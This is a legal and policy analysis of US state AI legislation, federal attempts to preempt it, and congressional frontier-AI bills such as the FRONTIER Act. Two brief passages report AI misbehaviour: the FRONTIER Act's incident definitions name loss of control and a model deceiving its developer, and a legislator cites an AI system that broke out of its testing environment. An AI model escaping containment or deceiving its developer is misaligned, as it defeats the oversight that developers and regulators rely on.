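David Sacks, while serving as the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 AI bills and described fifty states going in fifty directions, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*. Companies have to comply only with bills that become law. *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, counts 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 136 enacted. Only 26 of the new laws, about 2% of the bills introduced, put duties on private developers or deployers. Most of the others restricted deepfakes, applied only to public agencies, or took steps such as setting up a study group.

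The count of introduced bills is also inflated. MultiState includes bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition and budget incentives, and it counts New York's paired bills, one for each chamber, separately until they become law. Using a narrower definition, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found 210 bills that could affect private companies, about 20 of which passed. A Stanford report counted 150 AI laws for the same year, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026).

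More bills do not necessarily mean more laws. Goodwin reports more than 1,500 AI bills under consideration in 2026, but according to Pluribus News, states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, down from 121 a year earlier. The burden on companies can still grow in a slow year, because each year's laws add to those already in force and companies pay lawyers to watch bills that never pass.

Even a count of enacted laws is a poor measure of the burden they impose. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, describes a Tennessee law that makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. The same legislature passed another law that only orders a study of chatbot regulation. Each counts as one law, though the first could threaten a company's whole business. For a frontier developer, the three laws that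 matter most are those of California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

### What variation is good for

Differences between states also have benefits, which the cost estimates leave out. In 1932, Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis argued that a state could try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. For AI, one state could require outside audits while another relied on published frameworks, and other legislatures could then compare the results.

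Variation also protects a country from a single national mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that any legislature has a 20% chance of writing a seriously flawed rule. With one national rule, there is a 20% chance that everyone lives under a flawed one. If ten states of equal size choose independently, an average of two will get it wrong, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. The average share of people under a flawed rule is 20% either way, but variation helps because states with flawed rules can compare them with better ones nearby and copy those.

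The insurance is weaker if states copy one another's text, because they copy its mistakes too. It also protects less against severe harms from frontier models, because those harms can cross state borders.

States can also respond to what their residents want. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans, and lets people sue. Castro and colleagues note that the smart-home company Nest leaves facial recognition out of its products in Illinois. Residents lose a feature but gain control over their data, and people elsewhere keep the feature because Nest can switch it off by state. Uniform rules matter least to companies when a state regulates its own offices. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* lists this as the most common theme of the 2025 bills.

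State experiments are useful only if someone learns from them. MultiState reports that in 2025 no state enacted a bill like Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, and the Future of Privacy Forum saw legislators turn from sweeping frameworks to narrower transparency rules. These legislators could not have been learning from the effects of Colorado's law, because Colorado had postponed it until June 2026. They may have been responding to forecasts, lobbying or the likelihood of a veto.

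Better evidence would start with published results, such as how many incidents companies reported under each law, what compliance cost them and whether the reports led anyone to fix a problem. Researchers would then have to show that later legislatures adopted successful provisions more often than failed ones, even after accounting for party control and the influence of neighboring states, and that states repealed their own failed provisions.

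Comparing results across states requires some uniformity. If states define a serious incident differently, researchers can't tell whether a higher count reflects a more dangerous model or a broader definition. With a shared definition, they could test whether New York's 72-hour deadline produces useful early warnings or just unfinished reports. If the warnings proved useful and California shortened its own deadline as a result, that would be good evidence that one state had learned from another.

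## Can the US president or federal agencies displace state AI laws?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. In it, he first objects to the cost of a patchwork of "50 different regulatory regimes". He also accuses states of forcing ideological bias into AI models and of regulating beyond their borders. He wants Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until it does, he wants federal officials to sue states, withhold money from them and look for existing federal powers that might override their laws.

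### Why an order cannot repeal a state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The Supremacy Clause puts the Constitution, treaties and laws made under the Constitution above state law, and an order is none of these. A president can bind people outside the federal government only by using a power that the Constitution or a statute grants. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952, when it stopped President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

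*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is closer to the AI dispute. An international court had found that the United States violated a treaty by failing to tell arrested Mexicans that they could ask their consulate for help. President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to that decision, and Texas refused. The Supreme Court sided with Texas because Congress had not made the international decision binding in American courts and the president could not do so alone.

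Trump's order doesn't declare any state law void, and officials must carry it out "consistent with applicable law". Schmidt points out in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* that state statutes remain enforceable until a legislature amends or repeals them or a court strikes them down. A frontier developer therefore had the same duties under California law after the order as before it.

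Federal agencies can do more, because Congress can delegate some of its lawmaking power to them. A valid federal regulation overrides a conflicting state law just as a federal statute does, but only on subjects that Congress has assigned to the agency.

### The litigation task force and interstate trade

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but it also allows other arguments. The preemption argument has little basis, since there are few binding federal rules on AI for a state law to conflict with.

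The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer that states may not unduly obstruct that trade, even where Congress has passed no law, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down state laws that favor local companies over outsiders. Under a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they can also strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Challengers have often argued, as Trump does, that a state also may not control business beyond its borders.

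The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), makes that last argument much harder to win. California forbids the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states. The producers argued that the law therefore amounted to regulating farms outside California. All nine justices agreed that this effect was not enough to invalidate a law.

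Five of the nine justices voted against the producers under the *Pike* test, but they disagreed about why. Four of those five thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate trade, and three of the five doubted that judges can weigh money against a moral aim. However, six of the nine would keep the test, and five of the nine thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. A company with good evidence might therefore do better than the pork producers.

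California's frontier AI law would probably survive a challenge of this kind. It applies to developers inside and outside California, so it hardly favors local business. Under *Pike*, a developer would have to show how much the law burdens interstate trade, and existing estimates don't separate the cost of differing rules from the cost of strict ones. A judge would then weigh that burden against the law's protection from catastrophic harm. A challenge would be stronger if a state tried to regulate a model that nobody sold or used there.

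### Colorado changed its law before any judge ruled

The Justice Department first joined a lawsuit against a state AI law in a challenge to Colorado's 2024 act, SB24-205. The act covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about things like jobs, housing, loans and education. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes its main duties. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unequal results that nobody intended. Developers had to disclose how they trained a system and what risks of discrimination it carried. Deployers had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact and tell people when it played a part in a decision about them.

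Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, and its attorney general, Phil Weiser, both expressed reservations about the act. Legislators tried to amend it but could agree only on delays, the last of them to June 30, 2026.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser. It made four constitutional claims:

- the act compelled and restricted speech, in violation of the First Amendment;
- it regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce;
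- its key terms were too vague;
- it denied people the equal protection of the laws.

The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24, but only on equal protection grounds. It argued that a duty to prevent unequal results would push companies to treat people differently by race or sex. The Justice Department (2026) also objected to an exemption for systems meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". It left out the Commerce Clause, although that is the first argument in Trump's order. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department acted under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the attorney general join private equal protection suits. This approach suits a case against an anti-discrimination law but would be little use against a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident.

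No judge considered any of these arguments. The parties jointly asked the court to suspend the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung (2026) agreed in a *Minute Order* on April 27. xAI has yet to request a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block the law, and must do so within 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules. Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation of the law, or of any replacement from that legislative session, that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction.

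Colorado replaced its 2024 act before it took effect. The bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) begins on May 1, and Polis signed the bill, SB26-189, on May 14. The new law removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). That duty was the main target of the Justice Department's suit.

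According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, Colorado's replacement law still requires deployers to give notice when they use an automated system that materially influences an important decision. If a person is turned down or gets worse terms, the deployer must explain the system's role in plain language, and the person can ask for instructions on correcting wrong data. The law also provides for human review. It has no exemption for small companies, so a business too small for California's rules on automated decisions may still have duties in Colorado.

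The lawsuits may have influenced the timing of the new law more than its direction. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) links the law to months of legal and political pressure. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) gives a local explanation: legislators had been trying to revise the 2024 act since it passed, and its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, now called it "pretty aggressive". A working group that Polis convened had proposed a narrower law in March, before xAI sued. The legislative session was also ending in May, and the old act was due to take effect in June. Still, after two years of failing to agree, legislators reached a deal within weeks of the federal government's intervention. The suit gave supporters of the old act another reason to settle, because they could no longer count on anyone enforcing it.

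*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it. The Colorado Attorney General's Office must adopt rules before then. It published an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. If Attorney General Weiser adopted the final rules on December 20, xAI would have until January 17 to request its injunction, and the court would then need time to decide.

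Violations during that period would never be punished, because the order protects them based on when they occur. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes the order as pausing the whole law. Cooper and colleagues describe an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI, but the order's wording does not limit the protection to one company.

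Businesses apparently still worry about enforcement. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. Weiser's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw argues that this promise would not bind future enforcement.

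### What courts have decided in other states

xAI has asked for preliminary injunctions in two other states and lost both times. In California, a district court refused to block a law that requires developers to disclose what data they used to train their models. xAI appealed, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state urged the appeals court to uphold the refusal.

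Minnesota bans "nudification" tools, which make realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI argued that the ban violates the First Amendment. In August, the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department took no position on the injunction.

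The judge denied the injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge also found no irreparable harm, but didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case. xAI has appealed. Neither ruling settles how far the Commerce Clause or federal preemption limits state AI laws. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still listed a first ruling on the administration's own theories as something to watch for.

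### Broadband money as leverage

The federal government can use grants to influence states without having to win a lawsuit. Congress created the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021 to bring fast internet to places that lack it. States may have some of their share left over after paying for these connections. Trump's order tells the Commerce Department to deny these leftover "non-deployment funds" to states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows. The order doesn't affect the money for building connections.

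The order also directs agencies to assess whether they can attach similar terms to other grants. A state might have to promise not to pass a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, agree not to enforce it while receiving the money.

The legal theory is that a state can always refuse the grant. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, but the conditions had to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found that Congress went too far by threatening states with the loss of all their funding for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. That could exceed 10% of a state's budget, which left states no real choice.

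Coercion would be hard to prove for BEAD. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Missouri feared losing $900 million. Missouri spends roughly $50 billion a year, so the one-time loss would be around 2% of one year's budget.

A state's better argument would be that Congress never authorized the condition. In *Dole* and *NFIB*, Congress had set the conditions, whereas an agency can add only conditions that the statute permits. The BEAD statute doesn't mention AI, but it lets states spend grants on uses that the program's head considers necessary to the program's goals, and the administration could base an argument on that provision. The order accordingly directs Commerce to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband projects. A judge might find that connection weak, especially since the Senate rejected a similar link in 2025.

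The funding threat also depends on the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws. Commerce had until March 11, 2026 to identify those laws, but it had not published the list by April 29, according to Cooper and colleagues. Until it does, no state meets the order's test for losing the money. In June, the Associated Press found no indication that the White House had withheld any funds (published by ABC News as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

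### What the FTC and FCC can do

The order also calls for a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices. The statement would explain when that ban preempts state laws that make companies alter an AI model's "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) published a proposed version on July 1.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC assumes that people generally use AI to get accurate predictions and recommendations. A company that deliberately steers the results away from what people reasonably expect may therefore be deceiving them, even if it does so to obey a state law. Suppose a state required the developer of a hiring tool to prevent unequal results between men and women, and the developer adjusted the tool's scores to comply. Under the FTC's theory, the developer might be deceiving employers who expected the most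 accurate scores. The state law would then require something that federal law forbids, so federal law would override it.

The FTC's announcement describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". That is true of any state law, so the dispute is over whether there is a conflict at all. The privacy group EPIC (2026) replies that obeying a consumer protection law isn't deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A company could also avoid the conflict by telling customers that it adjusts the scores, since they would then not be misled.

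The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that disclaimers would make matters worse. It argues that the FTC would judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment. It also warns that vague wording would make it easier for officials to informally pressure developers. *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) reports that even among supporters of preemption, some worried about free speech and others thought the proposal might not work.

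Even a final statement would be guidance, which does not bind courts. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court did not defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view, stated in the preamble to a regulation, that its drug-labeling rules preempted state lawsuits. Courts would probably not defer to the FTC's view of its own statute either. The FTC's theory also has little to do with most duties on frontier developers, because a company can publish a safety framework or report an incident without changing its model's outputs.

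Tech Policy Press notes that the proposal was almost four months late. It used Colorado's 2024 act as its example seven weeks after Polis had signed that act's replacement. Comments closed on July 31. The statement is not final; on November 29, Broadband Breakfast still described it as proposed.

The part of the order that matters most for frontier developers requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC's deadline is 90 days after Commerce publishes the list of onerous laws, so the delay at Commerce also delays the FCC.

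The FCC may also lack the power to set such a standard. Congress gave it authority over communication by wire and radio, which does not include training an AI model. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the agency could not stop states from passing net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic alike, because it had just disclaimed its own power to impose such rules. California's net neutrality law later survived an industry challenge.

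### Which state bills changed under pressure

Tennessee offers the clearest evidence that federal pressure worked without a court ruling. On March 24, 2026, Republican state senator Ken Yager promoted his bill to regulate both large frontier models and companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Two weeks later, he supported an amendment that removed the frontier model rules. MultiState attributes the change to White House intervention. His reversal is better evidence of pressure than a bill that fails because the legislative session ends.

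The evidence from other states is weaker. In Missouri, a broad AI liability bill met opposition over the $900 million in broadband money. Frontier model bills in Utah, Nebraska and Florida stalled or changed after federal pressure, according to MultiState. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) adds that the administration put direct political pressure on Republican allies in Utah and Florida, and that Virginia lawmakers held back because of the funding threat. But most AI bills fail in any year, and some of these would have failed anyway.

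Despite Trump's threat, the Illinois legislature passed a frontier AI bill with duties like those in California and New York, plus an independent audit. The vote was nearly unanimous, with most Republicans in favor. The bill's sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the threat, saying "we're pretty independent". The Associated Press reported that legislators across the country introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

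Party ties probably explain much of this difference, since the funding threat applied to Illinois as much as to Missouri. A Republican legislator who defies a Republican president risks losing support within the party, which is a smaller worry for Illinois Democrats. This explanation fits less well in Virginia, where the money seems to have mattered more.

Pressure also changed which subjects legislators chose. Many turned to companion chatbots, which MultiState attributes partly to the order's exemption for child safety. That exemption only keeps officials from proposing that Congress override state child safety laws. It doesn't stop the task force from suing over them. But the White House has said it won't target laws that protect children, and legislators seem to have relied on that.

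Without winning a case, the administration got the frontier rules removed from Tennessee's bill and probably hastened Colorado's retreat. It did not remove the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois. A developer that sells its models nationwide still has to comply with all three, so the change in Tennessee spares it at most one more set of filings. Tennessee's residents lose the chance to have their own attorney general enforce such duties. A later president could also revoke the order, and legislators could then reintroduce the same bills.

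### The White House accord

The administration has also sought promises from companies. On September 29, 2026, companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to refer to all AI.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

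These promises overlap with state AI safety obligations but don't displace them. A voluntary commitment isn't a federal law, so a company can't use it as a defense when a state enforces its own statute. Missing a December deadline carries no legal penalty in itself, although the FTC could bring a deception case against a company that lied to the public about keeping its promises.

The accord could still reduce duplicated work. Illinois requires an independent auditor to check whether a developer follows its own safety policies. A developer could hire one auditor for both the accord and the Illinois law, provided that the audit met every requirement of the law. If the accord's standards turned out to be weaker, the developer would still have to meet the remaining Illinois requirements.

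## What have Congress's AI bills left to the states?

Unlike the president's order, an act of Congress can end a state's AI safety obligation. Since May 2025, members of Congress have made proposals ranging from a ban on nearly all state AI laws to a national minimum that would leave stricter state laws in force. None had become law by early December 2026.

### Why a few words decide so much

When Congress expressly preempts state law, courts start with the wording of the clause, and small differences in wording matter. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a boat's propeller killed his wife. Federal boating law barred states from enforcing a different "law or regulation". The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, partly because those words cover statutes and agency rules but not negligence law, the general duty of reasonable care developed by judges case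 by case. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The federal law on medical devices, which Bullock cites as an example of very broad preemption, bars any state "requirement" that differs from federal requirements. The Court held that negligence law also imposes requirements, and the patient lost.

Under field preemption, very thorough national regulation displaces state law without such a clause, but courts usually define the field narrowly. Bullock notes that the Atomic Energy Act keeps states from regulating the construction and operation of nuclear plants or acting out of concern about radiation, yet many other state laws on nuclear plants survived. A California law stopped the approval of new plants until the national government found a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 because California's reason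 was economic.

In conflict preemption cases, judges have more discretion when they ask whether a state law obstructs Congress's purpose than when they ask whether a company can obey both laws. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that Honda was negligent because her 1987 car had no airbag. The federal statute had a savings clause that expressly preserved ordinary liability claims, but she lost because the Transportation Department had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and a verdict for her would have taken that choice away. A savings clause can therefore protect less state law than its wording suggests.

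### From all AI laws to model development

In May 2025 the House passed the first and broadest proposal, a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The moratorium exempted generally applicable laws, which treat AI like any other technology, but the bill did not replace the state rules with national ones. The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. But a budget bill may contain only budgetary provisions, so senators tied the moratorium to new broadband money.

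Bullock recounts that as opposition grew, negotiators renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and cut it to five years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, its main supporter, argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American companies in competition with China. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew from a compromise because she thought it would weaken protections for children and artists. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

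Congress has occasionally removed state rules without replacing them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 did so, but only for airlines' "rates, routes, or services". States kept their laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else. Bullock compared the moratorium to a ban on every state law about airplanes.

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 with the annual defense bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes one every year. The attempt began to falter before the text was public. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill was not the best place for the measure, and the final bill left it out. Trump signed his executive order days later.

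The White House's recommendations of March 2026 treated developing AI differently from using it. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and asked Congress to keep states from regulating it. States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those against fraud, their zoning power over AI infrastructure, and control over how their own police and schools used AI. But Congress would override any state AI law that imposed "undue burdens". Since almost every rule burdens someone, that phrase could cover much more than laws on AI development.

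On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and would face liability of up to $1 million a day for violations.

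Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office listing the state laws the draft would affect. California would lose its law on disclosing training data, which xAI had failed to block in court, and part of a law on watermarks. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although the draft did not legally distinguish this from preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could preempt all three.

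The draft angered groups that wanted strong federal rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that it would make the states' minimum protections the federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

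Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced a narrower bill on July 23. H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained a frontier model or started to | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
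| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

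A critical safety incident could be the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a loss of control over the model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

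The yearly auditor would check whether a company followed its own framework. The verification organization would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The Illinois law requires only the first kind of audit, so the federal bill is stricter in this respect than the strictest state law.

The tiers have a gap, because a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a model for its own research and sold almost nothing would be in the lowest tier. It would not need a safety framework or an audit, even though the bill regulates risks from internal use.

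If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

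The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say it would combine national protection with a single rule. Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, points to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the bill imperfect but wants something that can pass.

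### What section 9 would take from the states

The FRONTIER Act's section 9 forbids a state to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing catastrophic risks and how the developer handles them;
- outside audits and verification related to those risks;
- reporting incidents to a government.

The bill preserves generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, most rules on using AI, and states' control over their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws as the bill's targets.

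The word "new" is ambiguous. If it means "adopted after this act", the three existing laws remain in force, which is plainly not what the sponsors want. If it means "beyond what this act requires", a state could copy the federal duties into its own law but not add to them. For example, it could require incident reports within 72 hours but not within 48. A court could also follow the sponsors' summary and treat all three state laws as preempted, including the parts that match federal duties. Judges may consult the summary, but it isn't law. Deleting "new" would remove most of the doubt.

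The bill would also replace state incident-reporting law with a much narrower federal duty. It requires reports only from frontier developers, but section 9 covers "safety or security incidents" involving any AI model. Section 9 might therefore block a state from requiring the maker of a small diagnostic model to report missed cancers, even though nothing in the bill would require that report. The state could still require the hospital to report them, because the hospital is a deployer. Carson seems to have had such cases in mind when he warned, in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that drafting problems could affect laws protecting patients and consumers.

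The same mismatch would matter if smaller models became dangerous. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's computing threshold, but only Congress could lower it. A company that trained a model with 10^25 operations would owe no federal incident reports, whatever the model could do, and a state probably couldn't require them either. But states could probably still require safety frameworks and audits from smaller developers, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models.

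Some state laws fall outside all three forbidden areas but may still be preempted. For example, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk requires no disclosure, audit or report. But section 9 preserves state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no obligations on developers about training or release. A developer would argue that Congress meant to keep states out of release decisions, and that a state ban would interfere with the emergency powers it gave the secretary. The state would reply that this condition limits one exception and doesn't create a fourth forbidden area. Both arguments are reasonable, and the text doesn't settle which is right.

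ARI also objects that state law would lose its force before the federal system was ready. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, section 9 would preempt state law that day. Commerce would have until August 28 to open its incident reporting system, and existing large developers would have until March 1, 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. If Commerce licensed the first verification organization able to take clients in December 2027, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire one. Delaying preemption in each area until the matching federal duty began would fix this without giving up the single standard.

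ARI also complains that the July bill's preemption never expires, that workers get no channel for reporting violations, and that developers would judge for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justify releasing it. The June draft preempted more subjects, but only for three years, and according to DLA Piper it included whistleblower protections.

The narrower scope won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology, now backs the bill because it leaves states their laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still asked for improvements, according to a statement republished by Capitol Releases.

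### The turn to a national floor

In November, Trahan revised her proposal so that it would preserve state rules stronger than the federal ones. The change would make the FRONTIER Act's requirements a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a limit on what they could require.

On November 19, another group of House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent, and would provide for civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Maloy's support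 is notable because Utah's frontier bill had stalled under White House pressure that year. Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the bill's text.

Supporters of a ceiling think a federal floor gives up the main benefit of national law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, a Cato Institute commentary on another Democratic proposal, argues that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute". A floor does let states set different rules above the minimum, but where those rules differ only in strictness, a developer can still follow the strictest rule everywhere.

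A federal floor also needs a way to decide whether a state or federal rule is stronger. Suppose a state required a yearly audit and published the whole result, while federal law required a review every six months and allowed heavy redactions. The state rule would be stronger on disclosure but weaker on frequency. A statute could avoid this comparison by letting states add any duty that a developer can meet while obeying federal law. Courts would then have to deal only with cases where a developer couldn't comply with both.

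### Four state duties under each proposal

The table assumes a state that requires frontier developers to have a yearly outside safety audit, protects AI workers who report dangers, and limits what chatbots may say to minors. Its courts also apply ordinary negligence law. "Unclear" means that the wording supports more than one answer or that the proposal does not address the point. The table omits the defense bill because its text was never public.

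| Proposal | Yearly safety audit | Whistleblower protection | Chatbot rules for minors | General negligence law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Unclear | Probably blocked for ten years | Probably survives |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Blocked | Unclear | Unclear | Probably survives |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Blocked for three years | Unclear | Probably survives | Probably survives |
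| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Blocked | Probably survives | Survives | Mostly survives against developers; mostly blocked against licensed verifiers |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Survives if stronger | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives against developers; unclear for verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Survives if stronger | Probably survives | Probably survives | Unclear until there is a bill |

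Whistleblower protection is hard to classify because it regulates employers in order to make models safer. The June draft preempts laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, and a law against firing whistleblowers arguably doesn't do that. Yet Trahan's office listed whistleblower protection among the standards that belong at the federal level. State protections seem more likely to survive under the FRONTIER Act, since section 9 covers disclosures by a developer and not by its workers. If they were preempted, the bill would offer workers no federal protection to replace them.

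The White House recommends letting states keep general laws that protect children. These include bans on selling sexual images of children, but a rule for companion chatbots applies only to AI. Whether the chatbot rule survives depends on whether Congress copies the White House's emphasis on general laws or writes a separate exception for minors, as the FRONTIER Act does.

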